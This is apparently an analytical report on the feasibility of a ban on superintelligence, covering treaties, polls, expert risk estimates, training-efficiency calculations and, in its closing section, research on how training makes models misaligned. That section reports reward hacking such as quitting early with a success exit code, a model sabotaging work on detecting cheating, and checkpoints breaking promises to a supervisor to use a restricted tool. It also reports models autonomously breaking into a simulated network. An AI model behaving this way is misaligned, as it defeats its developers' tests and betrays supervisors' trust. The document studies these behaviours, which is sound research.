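|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High: large plants, detectable tests | Low | Very high | A few dozen states | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than Kennedy feared |
| Biological weapons | Low: same equipment as medicine | Low | Doubtful | Many states, some small groups | No open arsenals, one vast secret programme |
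| Cloned or edited children | Low until birth | Low | None | Many laboratories | No confirmed clones, three edited children |
| Nuclear power | Very high | Moderate | Indirect | A few dozen states | Near-standstill in some countries, growth in others |
| Superintelligence | High for big data centres, low for research | Potentially enormous | Potentially enormous | A handful of companies today, more as costs fall | No ban yet |

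In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Aaron Scher discusses several of these differences. Large data centres are easy to find. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Small clusters are harder to locate, and Scher considers verifying a ban on research one of the plan's weak points.

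Profit is a much bigger obstacle to this ban than it was to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scher puts the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion. Nvidia's sales alone were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, 13 times as much. Scher compares the $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value, which was $4 trillion when he spoke, but this overstates the gap because it sets one industry's sales against the value of a company's shares. The chemical companies could also sell substitutes, while an AI company forbidden to build its next model might have nothing comparable to offer.

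Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. The same improvements also make AI more useful and more dangerous, so there is no clear equivalent of letting countries have reactors but not bombs. Scher finds one difference that favours a ban, which is that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its owner too.

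The earlier bans could also succeed despite some failures. Having nine nuclear powers instead of 20 counts as a success. If the supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, a single violator could cause a catastrophe, and by that standard the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons both failed.

### What the historical record leaves out

People have held back technologies more often than a list of famous treaties suggests, because people forget projects that were dropped or never started. Far more people have heard of the atomic bomb than of the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States spent years developing and then dropped in 1961. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon some 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Soviet officials refused to fund an early national computer network. In the early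 1990s the Pentagon's research agency wound down a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

Secret violations make bans seem to have held longer than they did. If Pasechnik had not defected and exposed the Soviet programme, historians might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success for much longer. Other programmes may still be secret.

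It is also hard to tell why governments gave up a technology. The nuclear-powered bomber was expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles were making it unnecessary, so its cancellation is weak evidence that governments will give up something they badly want. Governments also tend to ban weapons they do not much value, as the American decision of 1969 to give up biological weapons suggests. A ban on superintelligence would require them to give up something many of them expect to be very valuable. The history is therefore better evidence that restraint is possible than of how likely it is in this case.

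### Would some countries defect?

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no government that understood the threat would defy a ban, because building superintelligence would be suicide and leaders seldom choose suicide. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them. They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it believed superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

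A simple calculation shows why that belief matters so much. Suppose a leader assigns a value of 1 to sole control of superintelligence and -9 to the destruction of everything.

- At a 5% chance of catastrophe, building is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the leader goes ahead.
- At 10%, it is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the leader is indifferent.
- At 20%, it is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the leader holds back.

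A leader who expects a rival country to build superintelligence anyway cannot avoid the danger by abstaining, and may prefer to race for a chance of winning. Even governments that deeply fear superintelligence would need to be confident that others were complying with a ban, so inspections matter even when every country wants the ban to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares would back the treaty with force if necessary. They cite the limited US strike on Iran in June 2025, which was meant to disrupt its nuclear programme. That precedent is not very reassuring, since 82% of Americans told YouGov in July 2026 that they were concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons. A threat of force is also much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the leading AI companies. North Korea has never used its bombs, but it did build them, and building is the step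 that a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent.

### How likely AI researchers think catastrophe is

If the decision to defect depends on beliefs about the danger, the opinions of AI researchers are relevant, since governments will ask them for advice. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 replied. One version of its main question asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

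Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a government might gamble if the risk were 5%. Some researchers put the risk higher. Scher and colleagues note that 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

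Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI research, declined an invitation to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

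That last point answers the charge that worried people skewed the result, but an estimate from someone who has hardly considered the subject is not worth much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Asking only people with a strong interest in the subject would not fix this. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at a Harvard talk on the subject answered a similar question, and their median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%.

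In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate for the period to 2100 was 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030, and 2% if it remained only a capable assistant. The experts evidently think slower progress is safer, but they were not forecasting the effects of a ban, which could bring its own dangers.

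### What the public wants

Support for a ban in American polls ranges from about a fifth of voters to more than two-thirds, depending on the question. The best example is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. It compared a ban with two alternatives, describing the ban in almost the same words both times. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proved it safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models to the ban by 66% to 21%.

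The safety measures offered included preventing AI from "evading human control". People who believe that companies can do this have little reason to want a ban, since the case for a ban is largely that companies cannot. The poll therefore shows voters' preferences only on the assumption that guardrails work. The institute's commentary on the results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that support for banning a local data centre similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

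In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is effectively a conditional ban. However, the statement did not say that building such AI would be illegal or mention any drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders bill's temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent prohibition of superintelligence. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that 68% were in favour and 25% against. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, an unusually small gap for a bill with two left-wing sponsors.

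Two surveys by the communications firm Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence for respondents. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 adults read a description of AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. 64% said it should never be developed, or not until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, including 30% who chose "never". The respondents also read that many researchers thought such AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a "clear disconnect" in the results between the public and the leading AI companies.

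A year later, the firm asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question, and 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Both the question and the population had changed, so the drop from 64% to 58% does not show a trend.

Polls that do not propose a ban find widespread unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in September 2026, while 8% thought progress was too slow. Its panel was recruited at random, which makes its sample more trustworthy than most of the others. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Yet the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, is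 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Competition with China could weaken support for a ban. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China. But the Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that more Americans thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was, which gives opponents of a ban an obvious argument. When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and mentioned the objection that China might carry on without restrictions, support was only 55%. A treaty would require far more than shared standards. It would also need support in China and other countries, which these polls didn't measure.

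### Support for keeping a ban, and for lifting it

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. Keeping a ban would mean forgoing better products, and perhaps medical treatments, year after year, without seeing the disaster that justified it. Many people are already fatalistic about superhuman AI. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected somebody to develop it, and only 23% thought that something would prevent it.

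Small yearly risks of collapse add up over the periods that supporters have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a delay of eighty years might well be enough. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 45% chance of lasting forty years (0.98^40) and about a 20% chance of lasting eighty. An 80% chance of lasting eighty years would require a yearly risk below 0.3%. The real risk would change over time. It might fall as people got used to the ban, as they have to the rule against cloning, or rise as computing became cheaper.

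A companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which supports a ban, accepts that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that the world will need some other way out. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* makes strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, so a frightened public could keep it in place even after scientists had worked out how to build superintelligence safely. The history of American nuclear power suggests that this kind of caution can last a long time. The statement does not define strong support, but if it meant two-thirds of the public, the 30% who said in 2025 that nobody should ever build superhuman AI would need only a few more percentage points to stop the ban from being lifted.

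## How capable AI would remain, and could still become, under a ban

Progress over the past year suggests that if a ban were adopted even slightly later, the AI it left in use would be much more capable.

### What a ban adopted now would leave in use

The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate an AI agent's work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A ban adopted today would therefore leave people with AI that could handle about two in five such projects, compared with one in forty if the ban had been adopted in October 2025.

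Many jobs lack the clear brief that freelance projects tend to have. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to the group's summary in *Our latest work*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in. As recently as April, it had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network. The new test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched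 off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public versions. A ban that let people keep such models would depend on those safeguards for as long as it lasted.

AI research is the ability that matters most to a ban, because a model that can do it can help people get around the ban's limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the underlying measurement is uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's best estimate was that benchmark scores improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)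 adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. It also judged that faster growth in the scale of training did not explain the acceleration. If so, a ban that only limits the size of training runs would leave the causes of the acceleration in place.

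EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on research by its agents. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the rise since March may be due to researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

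OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and judge results, and METR found that AI had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. A ban adopted now would therefore leave researchers with very productive AI assistants that they could run in large numbers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

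Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as an existing model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when unreleased models are included. If a ban allowed unreleased models too, the best AI in use could improve sharply after the ban began, without any further training.

### How models could improve without larger training runs

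If a ban caps the number of operations anyone may use to train a model, developers could still make better models in at least five ways.

Better algorithms let a model learn more from each operation. The best-known example is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in a 2017 paper. It processes all the words in a training passage at once instead of one after another, which suits the chips that AI companies use. *Why a research ban?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits that paper with starting the boom in language models.

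Better data has a similar effect. A model learns more from clean text, worked solutions and problems with checkable answers than from the same amount of random web pages. Existing models can write and filter much of this material, so developers would still have a good source of it if a ban left those models in use.

Developers can also use more computing power for each answer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they reply, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits them with speeding up progress on three of the four measures it examined. Making a reasoning model takes extra training, which a limit could cover, but a finished model can work longer on a problem without further training.

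The software around a model also affects what it can do. If an engineer gives a model a web browser, a file for its notes and a second copy of itself to check its work, the same model may finish projects that it could not finish in a chat window.

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large model R1, to improve much smaller models. This kind of training can take very little computing. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a short piece of text). Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of examples would therefore take 6 × 7×10^9 × 10^10 = 4.2×10^20 operations. That is less than a twentieth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22, and a legal cluster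 of 16 H100 chips could do it in about 15 hours. The calculation leaves out the small model's original training, which took far more computing, but anyone can download a model that has already been through it.

Distillation mostly spreads ability that already exists, since the new model is usually less capable than the one it learns from, but it would still make a ban harder to enforce. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If small models kept catching up after a ban had frozen the frontier, much of the most capable AI in use would be running on home computers, where data-centre inspectors would not see it.

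### How quickly training is becoming more efficient

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, reports a rate close to the threefold yearly fall in computing needs behind the MIRI draft's research ban. It found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given ability halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

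Those data end before reasoning models appeared, and the recent pace may be higher. METR's report suggests this, but it is based on benchmark scores rather than training efficiency. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so later estimates may be no more precise.

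*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives good reason to think the pace would slow under a ban. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which explained a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten, for a total below 100-fold.

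Much of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew as they used more computing. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the gain they could explain. Many of the other innovations they tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

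If future breakthroughs resemble the transformer, a limit on training runs would stop developers from reaching the sizes at which a new design helps most, and researchers from running the large experiments that reveal which designs help at that scale. However, this evidence depends heavily on one transition, and nobody knows whether the next important idea will be of the same kind.

### Why a 13-fold fall in price is a different measurement

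Epoch AI also reports a much larger figure, which people could easily mistake for a measure of training efficiency. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53^4).

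The cost of using a finished model can fall for reasons unrelated to training. Chips get cheaper, companies compete on price, and engineers find ways to serve more users with the same machine. A developer may even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Estimates of how fast the price falls also vary a great deal. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a broader set of listed prices and found that the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, which is only about a halving. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly price drop that range from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

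Using the 13-fold figure to calculate the effects of training limits would give results that are far too high. Over five years it compounds to about 371,000, compared with 243 for a yearly tripling. The price of use does affect how many copies of a permitted model people can afford. If that price really fell 13-fold in a year, the money that runs 1,000 agents this year would run 13,000 next year.

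### What a fixed threshold would allow after five years

If training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations after t years can do what took C × g^t operations at the start. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations could, after five years, do what took 10^24 × 3^5, or about 2.4×10^26, operations at the start. If efficiency instead grows by about 12% a year (a factor of 3^0.1, or a tenth of that pace on a logarithmic scale), the same run could do what took about 1.7×10^24 operations at the start.

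The table adds a middle case of 1.5-fold growth per year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of at most 100-fold over eleven years in small models, which is roughly the same pace. Those models used far less than 10^24 operations, so the pace near the limit could well be higher.

| Years after the ban starts | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold yearly | A tenth of the tripling pace |
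|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0×10^24 | 1.5×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7×10^25 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.4×10^24 |
| 5 | 2.4×10^26 | 7.6×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 10 | 5.9×10^28 | 5.8×10^25 | 3.0×10^24 |

If training efficiency triples every year, in about two years the largest legal run could do what now takes 10^25 operations, the American bill's threshold for advanced AI. At a tenth of that pace, it would take 21 years. Small, unmonitored runs are more worrying. After a little over four years of tripling, 10^22 operations would do what 10^24 do now, and the legal 16-chip cluster can perform 10^22 operations in two weeks. At the slower pace, reaching that point would take 42 years.

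AI could also shorten these times. If permitted models let researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in one, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and legal runs would reach the equivalent of today's 10^25 in about a year. This assumption is pessimistic, because METR observed its doubling at a company with enormous amounts of computing for experiments. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if he is right, a limit on training would create a bottleneck.

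Governments could respond by lowering the limit, and Scher and colleagues expect that members could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. But to cancel out five years of tripling, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4×10^21. A 16-chip cluster could do a run of that size in six days. Inspectors would then have to watch machines that cost as much as a house, and there are many more of these than machines that cost as much as a power station.

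### The case for restricting research

This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Restricting research would probably be worthwhile even if people sometimes broke the rules, because slowing discovery to a tenth of its pace would reduce a five-year gain from 243-fold to less than twofold.

*Why a research ban?* argues that if people could ever train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would still fail sooner. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from having ideas in private, and that some might trade results through an underground network. But it argues that most people do not do seriously illegal things, so a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, and police and intelligence agencies could pursue the rest.

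The 99.9% figure is a guess, and the people least likely to obey might include some of the most able. Still, AI research today depends on salaries, conferences, shared code and expensive equipment. A law that removed most of these would surely slow the research, even if a few determined people continued at home.

A research ban would add little if finding good ideas takes large experiments, because the limit on training already prevents most of that progress. But if a clever person can find them with a pencil and a few chips, the limit on training does not help much and a research ban becomes essential. The ban would also be harder to enforce in that case, because police would have the most trouble detecting research that needs so little equipment.

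### What the restrictions would cost

A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually makes a harmless one cheaper too. If a ban restricted such methods, a hospital that wanted a better program for reading scans would have to do without some general advances in machine learning, or wait for officials to decide which ones it could use.

The restrictions could also hold back research on alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, began largely as safety research. It then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A strict censor might have stopped it. Ending a ban may require great progress on alignment, so blocking too much of this research could prolong the ban.

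Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to judge whether the remaining AI was safe, or whether officials were exaggerating the risk. And if American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm discovered there. Each would then have to trust the other not to run it in secret.

Suppressing an idea is also difficult in a country with a free press. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article for six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. Someone who learned how to build a hydrogen bomb would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone who obtained a sufficiently efficient algorithm might need only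 chips they already owned.

AI agents make enforcement even harder. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which work best when a secret project needs many people. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. A small group with that budget could do work that once took a large team, so fewer people could reveal the project. To catch such groups, inspectors might have to read what users ask permitted models to do, which would mean monitoring many innocent people.

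### Computing power that could speed a restart

Under a ban on training, people would still buy chips to run the models they still had. According to Epoch AI, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI processors called TPUs, together equivalent to two million H100s.

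At half their theoretical speed, two million H100s do about 10^21 operations a second. They would reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations in 17 minutes, and a thousand times that limit in under twelve days. No single project could easily use all of them at once, because they have different owners and are in different places, but they are only three months of one supplier's output.

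If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 119 times as large after five years. If efficiency also tripled each year, developers could train with nearly 29,000 times as much effective computing when a five-year ban ended. Capacity would probably grow more slowly, because there would be no new frontier models to buy chips for. Even so, the first large models after a ban could be far stronger than the last ones before it, and researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

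That would be manageable if governments lifted the ban deliberately and raised the limit in small steps. If the ban collapsed, companies and countries would have a strong incentive to use all their chips at once. Some chips might already be hidden. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, equal to the price of about 96,000 H100s in 2025.

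Governments could reduce the danger by limiting chip production, but people would then have less of the AI that the ban was supposed to let them keep. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves that could let a chip run a finished model but not train a new one. Until these exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

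## Experiments on whether training makes models misaligned

A ban that left today's models in use would probably let people keep retraining many of them, so it matters how training affects behaviour. Comparing a company's old and new models cannot show which change caused a difference in behaviour, because developers change the data, size and safety training together. In controlled experiments, researchers change one thing and compare the result with an otherwise identical model. These experiments show that training can make a model misaligned, sometimes with very little data, and that different training can prevent or repair the damage. There is much less evidence that greater capability by itself causes misalignment.

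### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions on unrelated subjects. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

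Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was harming someone without their knowledge.

The researchers had selected the eight questions, but the rate of misaligned answers was about 6% on a larger set that they fixed in advance. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. It was stronger in GPT-4.1, a more capable successor to GPT-4o; GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. This is weak evidence that greater capability makes the problem worse, because the two OpenAI models also differ in other ways.

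Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they linked to morally dubious characters in the text the model was first trained on. Adjusting this pattern increased or decreased the misbehaviour. On this account, training on insecure code leads the model to act like such a character, even when it is answering questions unrelated to code. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

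In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the fine-tuning schedule could teach a model a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. They found no strong run that learned the task as well and stayed better aligned overall. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A developer might therefore be able to identify in advance some of the questions that the model would answer badly.

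### When a model learns to cheat on its training

Few companies would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. Reward hacking is a more realistic cause of misalignment because it can arise in ordinary training. It means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model can write a program that quits early with an exit code that the grading software counts as success.

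In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaves in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its scores on unrelated tests of misbehaviour got worse. When the researchers asked it to help with a project on detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

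Safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case each worked better. The added line reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This resembles Betley's result with the security class, where the context also made the same acts legitimate.

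The added line, which researchers call inoculation prompting, does not stop the model from cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which training with it still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. The experiment cannot show how often the problem would arise on its own, because Anthropic's researchers chose vulnerable tasks and described the tricks beforehand.

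### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, meaning a program or another model that scores each attempt at a task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend. Højmark and his co-authors, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish the two kinds of model.

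Researchers took checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) from a single run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers measured how much a checkpoint sought reward by how far the two copies' behavior differed in the direction of what each had read the grader rewarded.

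In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Its honesty when the documents said that honesty was rewarded thus seems to have depended on believing that honesty would score well.

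To check whether the late checkpoint simply obeyed any authority more readily, the researchers ran the same comparison on coding style with other pairs of authorities, such as users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Those gaps stayed fairly flat during training, while the gaps in favour of the grader grew. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes a check on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had picked up the cheating less thoroughly.

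This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, because the checkpoints came from the same model. It is weaker evidence about released models, which OpenAI first puts through safety training. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others, and o3 dates from 2025.

### How reinforcement learning selects a trait

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. A habit that is more common among high-scoring attempts will therefore tend to spread even if the grader has no rule about it. The process resembles natural selection, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes it:

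ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait in the model's responses, and s is the trait score of a single response, for instance 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The weight ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term matters only if a response's trait score changes with the model, as it may when researchers measure a trait from activity inside the network. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever model wrote it.

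The first term, the covariance of ω and s, follows from the definitions. Each response now counts ω times as much as before, so the average of the trait changes from E[s] to E[ωs]. Probabilities still sum to one, so ω averages 1, and the difference E[ωs] − E[s] equals the covariance.

Suppose a model thinks about how to please the grader in 20 of every 100 attempts, and 15 of those 20 pass. Of the other 80, 40 pass. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose training moves all the probability onto the 55 attempts that pass. Each of those becomes 100/55 ≈ 1.82 times as likely.

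| Type of attempt | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the grader, passes | 15% | 1.82 | 27.3% |
| Thinks about the grader, fails | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| Doesn't think about the grader, passes | 40% | 1.82 | 72.7% |
| Doesn't think about the grader, fails | 40% | 0 | 0% |

The trait rises from 20% to 27.3%, then stops growing on these tasks because every attempt passes. But if the developers keep moving to new tasks on which the trait has the same advantage, its odds grow by half each round, and after five rounds it appears in about 65% of attempts. If only 5 of the 20 attempts had passed, perhaps because the grader was better at catching tricks, the first round would have cut the trait to 11%.

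Real training moves in much smaller steps. Soubki and his co-authors tested the equation on a small Qwen model doing arithmetic, where each question came with a hint that was sometimes wrong. They rewarded only correct answers, yet the hints' influence on the model changed during training, and the equation closely matched the change. In a simpler simulation with identical rewards throughout, traits spread if they happened to go with good answers and declined if they went with bad ones.

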